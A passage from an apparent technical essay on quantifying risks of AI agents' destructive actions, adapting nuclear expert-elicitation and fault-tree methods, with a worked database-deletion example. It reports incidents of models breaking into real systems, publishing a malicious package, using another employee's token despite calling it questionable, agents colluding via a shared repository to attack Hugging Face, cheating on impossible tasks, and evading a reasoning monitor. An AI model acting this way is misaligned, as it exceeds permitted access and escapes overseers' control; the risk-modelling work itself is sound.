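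The guidance sets out ten steps. In the first five, the organisers define the task, form the panel, write a plan, distribute the data and refine the questions, so the experts have the data well before they give a number. In the next four, the organisers train the experts and try out the questions, collect the judgements, integrate them and document the work. The tenth step is peer review by people who take part as the work proceeds. The principles apply to small elicitations as well as large ones, including a company's three-person panel. NRC lists further guidance on how to weight the experts as future work.

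### Panels on AI risk

AI risk researchers have started to use similar panels, mainly to estimate how much AI helps people who misuse it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

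The questions tie each probability to a test that an AI model can pass. For example, if a given task is the hardest coding task a model can solve, how likely is it that a criminal group with full access to the model could develop a certain type of malware? "Can solve" means succeeding more than nine times out of ten. Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. The experts answer again after a discussion led by experienced forecasters.

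The human panel covered only one of the nine attacks, ransomware against small businesses. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. Each had to give about 50 estimates, one for each of ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, and then give them all again after the discussion. This takes weeks or months, so the other eight attacks did not get a human panel.

The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as someone who knows that others disagree might do. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38. This check tests consistency rather than accuracy, since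 the whole group could be wrong.

Some answers look like mistakes. One expert's estimate of a quantity with AI assistance was a third of the baseline without it. Another expert gave the same number for all five levels of AI ability. Sending the fitted curves back to the experts, as the cable panel did, would have been a good way to check whether they meant these answers.

Murray and colleagues also pooled their experts' answers differently from the cable panel, which affects the result. NRC and EPRI pooled the answers for each hot short and then combined the pooled distributions in fault trees. Murray and colleagues picked one expert at a time, ran the whole model with that expert's numbers, and mixed the results. Suppose an attack needs two steps, and one expert gives each step a probability of 0.9 while another gives each 0.1. Pooling first gives each step an average of 0.5, so the attack's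 probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running the model separately for each expert gives 0.81 and 0.01, which average to 0.41. The second method is better when an expert's answers share an assumption, such as a high opinion of AI models.

The methodology paper also describes an easy way to check whether a reviewer is paying attention. Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. One reviewer is not much evidence, but any panel could repeat the test.

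### Can AI models replace the experts?

For the other eight attacks, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented experts with different cybersecurity backgrounds. They compared these simulated experts with the human panel on the ransomware case. The simulated probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the resulting total risk was sometimes less than a tenth of the human panel's figure.

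The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence that they were right, because all five were the same model. They sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI system, which contradicts the instructions, since that system could do everything the less capable one could. A second round of answers did not help. These results are for a 2025 model, and newer ones may well do better.

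*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to discuss the objections to using AI models to estimate AI risk. The most serious is circularity, because the model that estimates the risk is the same kind of system as the one that poses it. A capable model might slant its answer to influence how people treat AI systems. Its answers also depend on its training data, which may contain little about new risks. Policymakers may distrust the result even if it is accurate.

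Jackson and colleagues reply that human experts are an uncertain standard too, because few people understand both AI and a particular risk, and those who do are expensive and disagree with each other. The researchers would keep simulated experts but combine them with human oversight and check them against known outcomes wherever possible. Three of the researchers, including Murray, also worked on the cyberattack study, so they have some stake in the method. Still, checking against outcomes is the right test for human experts as well.

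Relying on simulated experts is more circular for destructive actions by agents, because a company might end up asking a model how often a nearly identical model deletes the wrong files. The argument from cost is also weaker, because a company that can run the model to get an opinion can usually also run it as an agent in a disposable copy of the system and count the deletions. Simulated experts are more useful for finding scenarios the panel has missed, because people can check each suggestion.

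### A panel for agent actions

A medium-sized company could get by with five estimators, one integrator and one peer reviewer. The estimators should include:

- an engineer who runs the company's storage and backups
- someone who uses the agent for real work every day
- an outside evaluator who has tested similar agents
- an investigator who has traced agent incidents through their logs
- a risk analyst who knows how people respond to alarms and confirmation prompts.

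The integrator should not submit estimates. A representative of the AI developer should attend to explain the tests, which nobody else knows as well, but should not submit estimates either, because the developer has an interest in low ones. Two proponents on the cable panel also served as data experts, but that arrangement should not be copied when one side controls most of the evidence.

The panel should not answer a question as broad as "how likely is the agent to delete our database?". One expert might think of a confusing folder name and another of a malicious web page, and their average would describe neither. It also helps to ask for counts out of a round number, since many people find these easier to imagine than small decimals. Good questions concern the gaps that tests leave:

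| What the tests leave open | Question for the panel |
|---|---|
| How real work differs from the test | In 1,000 real tasks where two folders have similar names and the agent may delete either, how often will it delete the wrong one? |
| What a new model version changes | The old version deleted the wrong folder in 3 of 100 trials. How often would the new version do so in the same trials? |
| How staff perform in an emergency | In 100 emergencies where the live database is gone but a backup is intact, how often will staff fail to restore it within a day? |

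The questions should name the agent's version, permissions and safeguards.

Suppose the rate in the earlier example, where an agent deletes the wrong folder at a rate of 0.03 when the names are confusing, comes from tests. Three experts then estimate the rate in real work. The first gives a mean of 0.015 because the company's folder names are easier to tell apart. The second sees no reason to expect a difference and gives 0.03. The third gives 0.09 because the agent's written reasoning suggests that it noticed the test and took extra care. With equal weights, the pooled mean is 0.045, which is higher than two of the three estimates because one large estimate can raise the average well above the smaller ones. The company should record the third expert's reason along with the result and, if possible, check it with a more realistic test.

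Before giving numbers, the panel should see the test results with the number of trials and scenarios, a sample of the logs (including uneventful ones), the list of what the agent can reach, and corrected accounts of similar incidents. A panel that had read only the first account of the PocketOS deletion would have believed that the backups were permanently lost. The integrator should withhold the company's own estimate and the other experts' answers until everyone has answered once, because people tend to stay close to the first number they see. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own work, where reviewers received finished baseline models to correct.

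### Declining to give a number

The cable panel gave no probabilities for the circuits that carry instrument readings, for which there were no applicable test data, or for the wiring inside electrical cabinets. It also left out the failures that the earlier electrical panel had called "incredible".

A panel on agents should decline to estimate a probability when a test would cost less than the discussion. Jackson and colleagues describe elicitation as partly a way to make up for poor evaluations, and warn that relying on it too much shifts the burden onto subjective judgement. The panel should also decline if its members still have different events in mind after the question has been rewritten, or if none of them has relevant evidence. Today, for example, it should decline to estimate how often a future model would delete files and hide the deletion. Pooling five guesses would produce a smooth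 curve that looks just like one based on experiments. If only one or two experts feel able to answer, the integrator should report their answers separately and not call them the community's view.

If a probability in the fault tree is missing, an analyst can set it to 1, as in the search for harmful combinations, and check whether the total risk is still acceptable. Suppose nobody will estimate how likely an agent is to find a stray token with full access to the company's storage. The company does not need the estimate if backups at another site, which the token cannot reach, keep the risk of permanent loss low enough even when the agent always finds the token. If the backups do not, removing the token or restricting its permissions is better than asking the panel to guess.

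## Estimating combinations when the actions are not independent

The product rule multiplies the probabilities of two events to get the probability of both. It works only if the events are independent, which was doubtful for the two drain valves with cables in the same burning tray. The rule that always holds is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

Suppose an agent silences an alarm in 1% of its runs and deploys a faulty program in 1%. If the two actions are independent, the product rule gives a 0.01% probability that it does both in the same run. Without assuming independence, the probability could be anywhere from 0% to 1%, because the agent can't do both more often than it does either one.

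Two events are dependent when the occurrence of one changes the probability of the other. The dependence can come from a cause that acts on both events, from a first event that makes the second more likely, or from an uncertain estimate that the analyst uses for both.

### Shared causes and knock-on effects

One fire can damage two cables in the same tray. Similarly, confusing folder names could lead two AI agents to make the same mistake. Suppose 2% of tasks involve such names, and each agent deletes the wrong folder with probability 0.3 in those tasks and 0.0001 in all others. Each agent's overall rate is then about 0.006. Multiplying the two agents' rates, as if their mistakes were independent, gives a probability of 0.000037 that both make the mistake on the same task. The correct figure is 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0018, almost 50 times higher.

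The folder names are the only link between these agents. An analyst who gives the confusing names their own event in the fault tree gets the right answer, because in this example the agents are independent once the names are known to be confusing. Nuclear analysts treat the fire the same way in their chain of probabilities.

In a knock-on effect, the first event itself makes the second more likely. Human errors often work this way, since an operator who has misread a situation will probably still be misreading it a minute later. Hamza's *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events* (2024) reports that the NRC's 1975 risk assessment treated some operator errors as dependent, because assuming independence can make their combined probability unrealistically small.

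A later method, the technique for human error-rate prediction (THERP), has simple formulas for this. If the second error would have probability *p* on its own, the formulas raise it as follows after a first error:

| Level of dependence | Probability of the second error | If p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 0.06 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 0.15 |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 0.51 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 |

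The analyst chooses the level of dependence by judgement, for example by asking whether the same person does both tasks within a short time. Even the low level gives a probability of at least 0.05, however small *p* is. The formulas could apply directly to a person who approves an agent's requests and has just approved a bad one.

### One uncertain estimate used twice

The third kind of dependence is in the analyst's knowledge, not in the equipment. If an analyst thinks the probability of a certain hot short is equally likely to be 0 or 0.02, the mean is 0.01. Squaring the mean gives a probability of 0.0001 that two valves of the same type both have the hot short. But the true value is the same for both valves, so the correct probability is the average of 0² and 0.02², which is 0.0002, twice as much.

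For a beta distribution, the correct mean of the square is

a(a + 1) / ((a + b)(a + b + 1))

The distribution for hot shorts between thermoset cables was Beta(0.36, 35.25), with a mean of about 0.010. Squaring the mean gives about 0.00010, while the formula gives about 0.00038, roughly 3.7 times as high. For three valves, the correct value is about 23 times the cube of the mean. For hot shorts within a cable, Beta(8.54, 11.74), the correct value for two valves is only about 6% higher than the square of the mean, because the tests left much less uncertainty about that probability.

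Small probabilities based on little evidence therefore need the largest correction, and many estimates for agents will be of this kind. For the agent with no harmful deletion in 500 trials, the estimate was Beta(0.5, 500.5). An analyst who squares its mean to get the probability for two copies of the agent gets a third of the correct value, even if the copies act independently.

NRC and EPRI call this a state-of-knowledge correlation. They tell analysts to check for it wherever several estimates come from the same data and to report any increase in the mean. A simulation can easily account for it by drawing one value from the distribution and using it for both events. Estimates from separate sets of trials don't need this treatment.

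### The cable panel's dispute about combinations

The 2014 volume of *JACQUE-FIRE* also gives guidance on combinations, but this guidance has a weaker basis than the rest. The project originally covered only single spurious operations. Its integrators worked out the rules for combinations late, in conference calls rather than in the structured workshops, and without the peer reviewers. The reviewers had advised giving multiple spurious operations less emphasis because the workshops had not addressed them.

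The guidance lets analysts treat the occurrence of two spurious operations as independent. It is stricter about how long they last:

- If both result from damage to the same cable, the analyst can take credit for only one of them clearing by itself. In most tests with two targets in a cable, both got power together and lost it at about the same time.
- If they result from damage to separate cables, the analyst can multiply the probabilities that they fail to clear, but the product may not go below a floor value of 0.00001.

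The integrators agreed on that number as a compromise, having failed to agree on how to calculate the dependence.

One of the four proponents strongly objected to using a floor in place of a dependence analysis. This proponent had looked at tests on grounded AC circuits in a hot gas layer, the hot smoke that collects under a ceiling. In six of these tests, two spurious operations occurred and at least one lasted more than a minute. In four of those six, both did. In the DC tests with a hot gas layer, whenever multiple hot shorts occurred, all of them lasted more than a minute.

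Four out of six is weak evidence by itself. The proponent compared it with an even chance, but six coin tosses give four or more heads about a third of the time. As the proponent noted, the fair comparison is lower than an even chance, because a test counted if either operation was long. Even against a chance of one in three, the result would occur by luck about one time in ten. But another proponent pointed out a physical reason for the durations to be related. Cables in a hot gas layer heat up slowly, and hot shorts tend to last longer when they do. Because slow heating is a shared cause, a separate duration curve for hot gas layers would remove at least part of the dependence. The first proponent considered this but thought it would overcomplicate the risk models.

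The proponents disagreed less about whether the operations occur at all. The first found no sign that a spurious operation in one cable made one in another cable more likely, but estimated a 78% chance that a second contact in the same cable would operate if the first did. If the first contact operates with probability 0.42, the joint probability is 0.33, whereas assuming independence gives 0.18. Analysts are permitted to treat occurrences as independent, with no exception for contacts that share a cable, so those who do this for a shared cable may underestimate the joint probability by a factor of nearly two.

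### What a floor value does

The effect of the duration floor depends on how many valves are involved. For AC circuits, the mean probability that a spurious operation never clears by itself is 0.0071, with a 95th percentile of 0.034. One proponent suggested using the 95th percentile for the second operation and 1 for any later operations. The table compares the rules.

| Rule for AC valves | Two valves never clear | Three valves never clear |
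|---|---|---|
| Multiply as if independent | 0.000050 | 0.00000036 |
| Multiply, with the floor | 0.000050 | 0.000010 |
| The proponent's suggestion | 0.00024 | 0.00024 |
| Same cable: credit for only one | 0.0071 | 0.0071 |

The floor raises the result for three AC valves by a factor of 28 but never changes the result for two. The result for three DC valves is 0.022 cubed, or 0.0000106, which is just above the floor. The floor therefore can't address the evidence from the hot gas layer tests, which mostly concerned pairs.

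One of the four integrators wanted a second floor, near 0.00000001, on the probability that the operations both occur and persist. Without it, multiplying the probabilities for three spurious operations could give 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, which the integrator called "ridiculously low". That result uses the lowest occurrence probability in the panel's tables, 0.00085, and a duration probability close to the existing floor. With one damaging fire per hundred years, it would mean one event in 20 quadrillion years, and no analyst knows enough about cables to justify such a number.

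The integrator admitted that there was no strict justification for the floor's exact value and would have accepted a lower one. The integrator argued partly by analogy with human error analysis, where analysts commonly keep the joint probability of several errors from falling below 0.00001, or 0.000001 in special cases. The other integrators were not comfortable with the extra floor, and the guidance does not include it.

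A floor on the combined probability prevents absurdly low estimates and takes almost no effort to apply. But it gives three valves in the same layer of smoke the same value as three valves that have little in common, so it can't help an engineer decide which cables to move.

### When independence overstates the risk

Dependence does not always make harm more likely. Christiansen and Worrell (2019), in *Probability Distributions for Multiple Fire-Induced Cable Faults Causing Spurious Component Operations*, studied valves that either of two damaged cables can operate. This is an OR gate, and if the faults are independent its probability is

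P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

For a motor-operated valve with thermoset cable and a grounded AC supply, damage to one cable operates the valve with a mean probability of 0.28. Damage to two such cables operates it with a probability of 0.48 if they behave independently, but 0.28 if they always behave identically. Assuming independence therefore overstates the risk here, and Christiansen and Worrell note that NRC and EPRI regard the assumption as "moderately conservative". At an AND gate, where harm requires both faults, assuming independence understates the risk, giving 0.08 where identical behaviour would give 0.28.

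Christiansen and Worrell wanted the full distribution as well as the mean, because risk assessments that use only means can understate the uncertainty. They drew 100,000 pairs of values from the 2014 distributions, combined each pair and fitted a normal distribution to the results. The table gives some of these results.

| Valve that either of two cable faults can operate | Mean | Standard deviation |
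|---|---|---|
| Motor-operated, grounded AC, hot shorts between cables only | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Motor-operated, grounded AC, hot shorts within or between cables | 0.48 | 0.098 |
| Solenoid, ungrounded DC, any hot short | 0.80 | 0.065 |
| The same solenoid valve, for at least seven minutes | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The normal distribution is a poor choice for the small probabilities. With the mean and standard deviation in the first row, about 18% of the distribution lies below zero, but a probability can't be negative. The Beta(0.78, 42.4) distribution has the same mean and standard deviation and stays between 0 and 1.

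The spreads also look too narrow when both cables are of the same type. An analyst gets the standard deviation of 0.098 in the second row by drawing a separate value for each cable, but both values express the same uncertain estimate. Drawing one value and using it for both gives a standard deviation of about 0.135. This hardly changes the mean at this OR gate, but at an AND gate it would raise the mean too.

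### The beta-factor model

Plant analysts have a standard way to handle dependence when they can't list every shared cause. Two pumps of the same design might fail together because of a design flaw or because a technician made the same mistake on both. Analysts call this a common-cause failure. The simplest model of it, the beta-factor model, assumes that a fraction β of each pump's failures come from causes that disable both. (The name has nothing to do with the beta distribution.) If each pump fails with probability *p*, then

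P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probability that both pumps fail is 0.00108, about eleven times the 0.0001 obtained by assuming independence. Nearly all of that probability comes from shared causes. A third identical pump would barely reduce it, because the model assumes that a shared cause disables every pump. In the fault tree, the shared cause is a single event, like the hot short that opens two valves.

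Risk assessments apply common-cause models, such as the beta factor, to random equipment failures but not to spurious operations. They already model the fire explicitly as a shared cause, so a beta factor would have to represent any dependence that remains.

An experimenter could estimate β for two copies of an AI agent by running both on the same scenarios. Suppose each copy deletes the wrong folder in 30 of 1,000 scenarios, and both do so in 18. If the copies failed independently, both would be expected to fail in only about one scenario. Here β is about 18/30, or 0.6. This estimate applies only to that mix of scenarios, since a set with more confusing folders would give different rates and perhaps a different β.

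### Copies of one model make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured shared errors mainly on questions with known answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two AI models both accept the same false claim. If the models' error rates are *p₁* and *p₂*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

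With error rates of 10% and 5%, the two models are both wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent. This rises to a maximum of 5% if the less accurate model is wrong every time the more accurate one is.

In one set of tests on 15 models, the correlation between errors averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At these correlations, two models with 10% error rates would be wrong together 4.2% or 3.3% of the time, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The relative difference measured in the tests was smaller, with pairs from the same family both accepting 9.8% of the false claims and mixed pairs 8.9%. A company that has one AI model check another therefore gains little by choosing a checker from a different family, and would usually do better to choose a more accurate one.

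*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found, however, that pairs of more accurate models tend to agree more often when both are wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

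These figures are good evidence against assuming independence, but they can't be used directly in a fault tree for agents. The models only answered questions and took no actions, and the correlation varies greatly with the type of question.

### One mistake behind many actions

An agent can take thousands of actions in a single run, and an early mistake can affect everything after it. The most detailed evidence is in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), in which Anthropic examines four incidents where Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them.

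One of the incidents consisted of four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 on the same exercise. In all four, the model mistook the same real company for its fictional target, which had a nearly identical name. The model, the task and the misleading name were the same each time, so the errors clearly had a shared cause. But Anthropic found these runs by searching for incidents, so "four out of four" can't be used as a conditional probability.

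In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that the internet it could see was simulated. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately, and they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly recognised such signs in its reasoning for only about 1% of its almost 1,900 actions. If it had judged each piece of evidence independently, with a 79% chance of being right, it would have made ten wrong judgements in a row only about once in six million tries.

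It is less clear that the false belief caused the actions. At one decision point, Anthropic added evidence that the system was real. The model's reasoning then mentioned that the system might be real in 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned that route only when told explicitly that the host was on the public internet. For a fault tree, the safer shared event is "the agent has committed to a harmful plan", because "the agent believes it is in a simulation" would suggest that correcting the belief is enough to stop the agent.

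Anthropic also found that a reminder of which systems the task covered worked less well when the model's own activity separated it from the next action. The reminder stopped Mythos 5 immediately in 90% of reruns when it came right before the next action, 55% with one turn in between, and 40% with three. An analyst who tested only the first case would put the reminder's failure probability at 0.1, when it could be 0.6 a few turns later.

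The third finding shows how much can depend on an unknown correlation. An internal research model that had broken into other companies' systems recognised a real company by name and stopped. When Anthropic reran it from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of the reruns. If the model has an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, 43% of runs will stop within 100 actions and 94% within 500. But if 5.5% of runs will stop and the others never will, 94.5% will continue until something else ends them. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth, but much longer reruns could show this.

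An agent's mistake can also cause a safeguard to fail. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. The monitor caught the other incidents and failed where the agent's reasoning was most misleading. Multiplying the agent's failure rate by the monitor's average failure rate would ignore this dependence.

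In each of these runs, one copy of a model worked alone, so the assessment provides no evidence about agents that influence one another. The rerun percentages also apply only to transcripts in which a model had already gone far off course.

### Agents that communicate

Knock-on effects can spread from one agent to another. In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on security exercises, intending to keep them isolated. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software repository, and roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

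The agents' actions had several common causes even before the agents communicated. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, which pushed them to look for ways to cheat, and they all used the same repository. Communication then made their actions more dependent on each other. One agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, another reproduced it and posted the result, and hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join in.

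Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined. If there were 20,000 agents in all, the 700 participants would be 3.5% of them, and a model of independent agents would predict about 19 participants among those 533, rather than the actual figure of at least 480.

That gap does not measure the effect of the message board, because the agents that found it were usually already looking for a way to cheat. To isolate the effect, an experimenter would have to give similar agents the same impossible tasks with and without a way to communicate. METR had no such comparison. It worked from transcripts of agents that had used the board. AI models did much of the reading and made errors that the investigators caught only later. The investigation did not set out to determine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

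The incident also shows a limit of any estimate that multiplies single-agent probabilities. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task but give the others useful information. An agent tested alone has no other agents to help, so the measured rate of this behavior would be zero.

### Teams in which nobody checks

Adding agents to a team can also make each of them less careful. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared a single agent with teams of one manager and eight programmers, with every agent running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the software caught.

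For three of the five Claude models tested, the team's score was 59, 36 and 35 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The other two models showed gaps of 1 and 5 points. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to discover that it missed sick patients, or to try to fix the problem once they found it. In a statistical analysis, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the tendency of bystanders to leave an emergency for one another to handle.

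A team's miss rate cannot be calculated from a single agent's, because each agent's own probability of missing a fault changes in a team. If one agent misses a dangerous fault 20% of the time, assuming independence predicts that eight agents would all miss it about once in 400,000 times, the opposite of what happened. The 20% comes from an agent that knows the whole program is its job, so even a perfect estimate of the correlation between agents would not correct the calculation. Adding reviewers did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

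Srinivasan and colleagues measured the quality of finished software, not how often particular harmful actions coincide. They also made the safety and cost goals impossible to meet together, so a low safety score partly reflects a choice between the two. The gaps varied too much for a general correction factor. The model with the 59-point gap had a gap of only 3 points on a second task, building a news recommender, and diffusion of responsibility explained the results of that task less well.

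### Starting assumptions for an agent model

Nobody appears to have published rules for dependence between agents' destructive actions. The rules proposed in the table are modelled on the one for two valves wired through the same cable, which is to assume complete dependence until a test supports a lower level.

| Situation | Cautious assumption | Test that could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, two harmful actions in a run | After the first, the second has probability 1 if the agent has permission for it | Let runs continue in a disposable copy of the system and count how often the second action follows |
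| Copies of one model facing the same triggering condition | β = 1, so all copies fail together | Run several copies on each of many scenarios and count joint failures |
| Agents that can exchange messages | Treat them as one agent with all their permissions | Compare runs with and without the channel |
| An agent and an AI monitor that reads its reasoning | The monitor misses any action for which the reasoning gives an innocent explanation | Run the monitor on transcripts of agents that went wrong |

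These assumptions will often be too pessimistic but, like setting a missing probability to 1, they show which tests are worth running. If the total risk is unacceptable when complete dependence is assumed, the company can measure the dependence or remove the shared cause, for example by giving the two actions to agents that have separate credentials and cannot communicate with each other.

A Bayesian network could represent partial dependence more naturally than a fault tree, since it stores the probability of each event for every combination of the events that influence it. Jackson and colleagues favour Bayesian networks over simpler risk models that treat variables as independent, but warn that experts find it hard to supply well-calibrated numbers for them. An event with five yes-or-no influences needs 32 conditional probabilities. When test data cover only a few pairs of actions, a fault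 tree with a few shared events is easier to fill in and check.

A floor is still useful as a last step, for combinations that pass all these checks and have an estimated probability of one in a trillion. The floor would be as arbitrary as the cable panel's, so the analyst should report the result both with and without it.

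## Worked example: an agent that deletes a database and its backups

Suppose a company lets an AI agent maintain its servers and databases. The agent could delete the live customer database and its online backup, which is stored with the same cloud provider. The company keeps a third copy offline, where the agent cannot reach it. How often should the company expect to lose the data permanently, and which precautions matter most?

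Every input in this table is invented for illustration.

| Input | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure tasks per year | 20,000 |
| Share of tasks under the triggering condition | 0.02 |
| Deletions of the live database in tests under that condition | 2 in 400 trials |
| Probability that the approval step lets the deletions through | 0.10 |
| Probability that staff cannot restore the offline copy | 0.05 |

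The triggering condition is a setup that leads the agent to mistake the production database for a test one. That happened at PocketOS, if the agent's explanation is right, and it reportedly happened again in July 2026. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame": how an AI reported its mistake) (Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's Reddit post about Claude Opus 5. The agent gave a database tool the address of the live database instead of the address of a scratch copy. The tool empties the database at that address before using it, so it reset all 22 tables of the developer's website. Backups saved only part of the data.

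Adding 2 deletions in 400 trials to the Jeffreys prior gives Beta(2.5, 398.5), with a mean of 0.0062.

### The fault tree

The top event is "the company permanently loses the data". Under it, an AND gate joins three conditions: the live database is gone, the online backup is gone, and staff cannot restore the offline copy. The live database is gone if the triggering condition is present, the agent sends a command to delete it, and the approval step lets the command through. The branch for the online backup has the same structure, with a command to delete the backup.

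The triggering condition and the approval step appear in both branches under the same names, because one task leads to both commands and one approval request covers both. Multiplying out the gates leaves a single minimal cut set with five events:

- a task meets the triggering condition
- the agent sends a command to delete the database
- the agent sends a command to delete the backup
- the approval step lets the commands through
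- staff cannot restore the offline copy.

An analyst who gave the approval step a different name in each branch would multiply by its 0.10 twice and get a result ten times too low. Doing the same with the triggering condition would make the result 50 times too low.

The agent meets the triggering condition 400 times a year and tries to delete the live database in about 2.5 of those tasks. The approval step lets through a tenth of these attempts, so the company loses its live database about once in four years. Including the offline copy gives

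20,000 per year × 0.02 × 0.0062 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.0125 per year

This would be the frequency of permanent loss if the company had no online backup. With a backup, the analyst multiplies this frequency by the probability that the agent also deletes the backup, given that it deletes the database.

### Three assumptions about the backup

| Assumption | Probability that the backup follows | Permanent losses per year | About once in |
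|---|---|---|---|
| The deletions are independent | 0.0062 | 0.000078 | 13,000 years |
| One credential covers both | 0.5 | 0.0062 | 160 years |
| Each has its own credential | 0.02 | 0.00025 | 4,000 years |

The rows differ only in the probability that the backup is also deleted when the database is. Changing it from the value for independent deletions to the value for a shared credential raises the estimated frequency of data loss 80-fold. If one request deleted both the database and the backup, as at PocketOS, the probability would be 1 and the company would lose its data about once in 80 years.

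The deletions of the database and its backup are unlikely to be independent if the agent thinks it is cleaning up a test system, because the backup would look like more test data.

Separate credentials make the second deletion harder but not impossible, so the invented value is 0.02, about three times the value for independent deletions. An agent can find a credential that nobody gave it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a test in which Mythos 5 had to submit a code change, but a security rule blocked the usual tool. The model found another employee's access token, wrote in its reasoning that using it was "ethically questionable", and then used the token anyway.

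### Carrying the uncertainty through

Two deletions in 400 trials give only a rough estimate of the deletion probability. The 5th and 95th percentiles of Beta(2.5, 398.5) are 0.0014 and 0.0138. With a shared credential, the other factors happen to multiply to exactly 1 per year, so the frequency of permanent loss ranges from 0.0014 to 0.0138 per year. With separate credentials, it ranges from 0.000057 to 0.00055 per year.

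The independent case has a much wider range, from 0.000004 to 0.00038, because it uses the uncertain rate twice. For the same reason, its correct mean is 0.00011, not 0.000078. This correction reduces the gap between independence and a shared credential from 80-fold to 57-fold.

Like the deletion rate, the 0.5 for a shared credential is a weak input. The company could estimate it from its tests by checking whether the agent went on to delete the backup after each of its two database deletions. If it did so once, the Jeffreys prior updates to Beta(1.5, 1.5), which has a mean of 0.5 but a 90% interval from 0.10 to 0.90.

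When several inputs are uncertain, an analyst can use Monte Carlo sampling to draw them all at random, as Christiansen and Worrell did for pairs of cables. Idaho National Laboratory teaches this method in a course for risk analysts.

### How the invented deletion rate compares with tests

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents as offline simulations. Nearly all had a control version that lacked only the hazard blamed for the incident. In ten simulations of agents acting on the wrong target, five recent models caused the reported harm in 17 to 21% of sessions, and never in the controls.

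That is about 30 times the invented rate. The simulations are harder than ordinary work because each starts from a case where an agent went wrong, but a company whose setup resembles one of them should expect a rate closer to the simulated one. With a deletion rate of 0.2, the shared credential leads to a permanent loss every five years. Assuming independence would then understate the risk 2.5-fold, compared with 80-fold at the invented rate, so dependence matters most when the single action is rare.

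An agent can also have a low average failure rate but fail almost every time in one scenario. Wang and colleagues ran the coding tools Codex CLI and Claude Code on ten simulations of destructive actions, three times each. Each tool caused harm in 3 of its 30 runs, and those were all three runs of the same simulation, in which the agent copies placeholders for files stored in iCloud and then deletes the originals. If both of the company's test deletions came from one scenario, the company needs to know how often that scenario comes up in real work.

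*InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for infrastructure agents, gives a figure that happens to be close to the invented one. A review of 515 logged trials flagged three destructive actions on files, including the deletion of live database replicas. This is weak support, because the review reported what screening found and did not calibrate a rate.

Any measured rate also goes out of date quickly. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the failure rate on a test of destructive actions in production fell from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. If all of these failures were deletions, switching from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview would change every result in the example about 30-fold or more.

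Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that differences between models explained only 2% of the variation in harm, while differences between simulations explained 75%. Their five main models were all in use at about the same time, which probably explains much of the contrast. A company choosing among current models may therefore learn more from testing its own setup than from comparing models.

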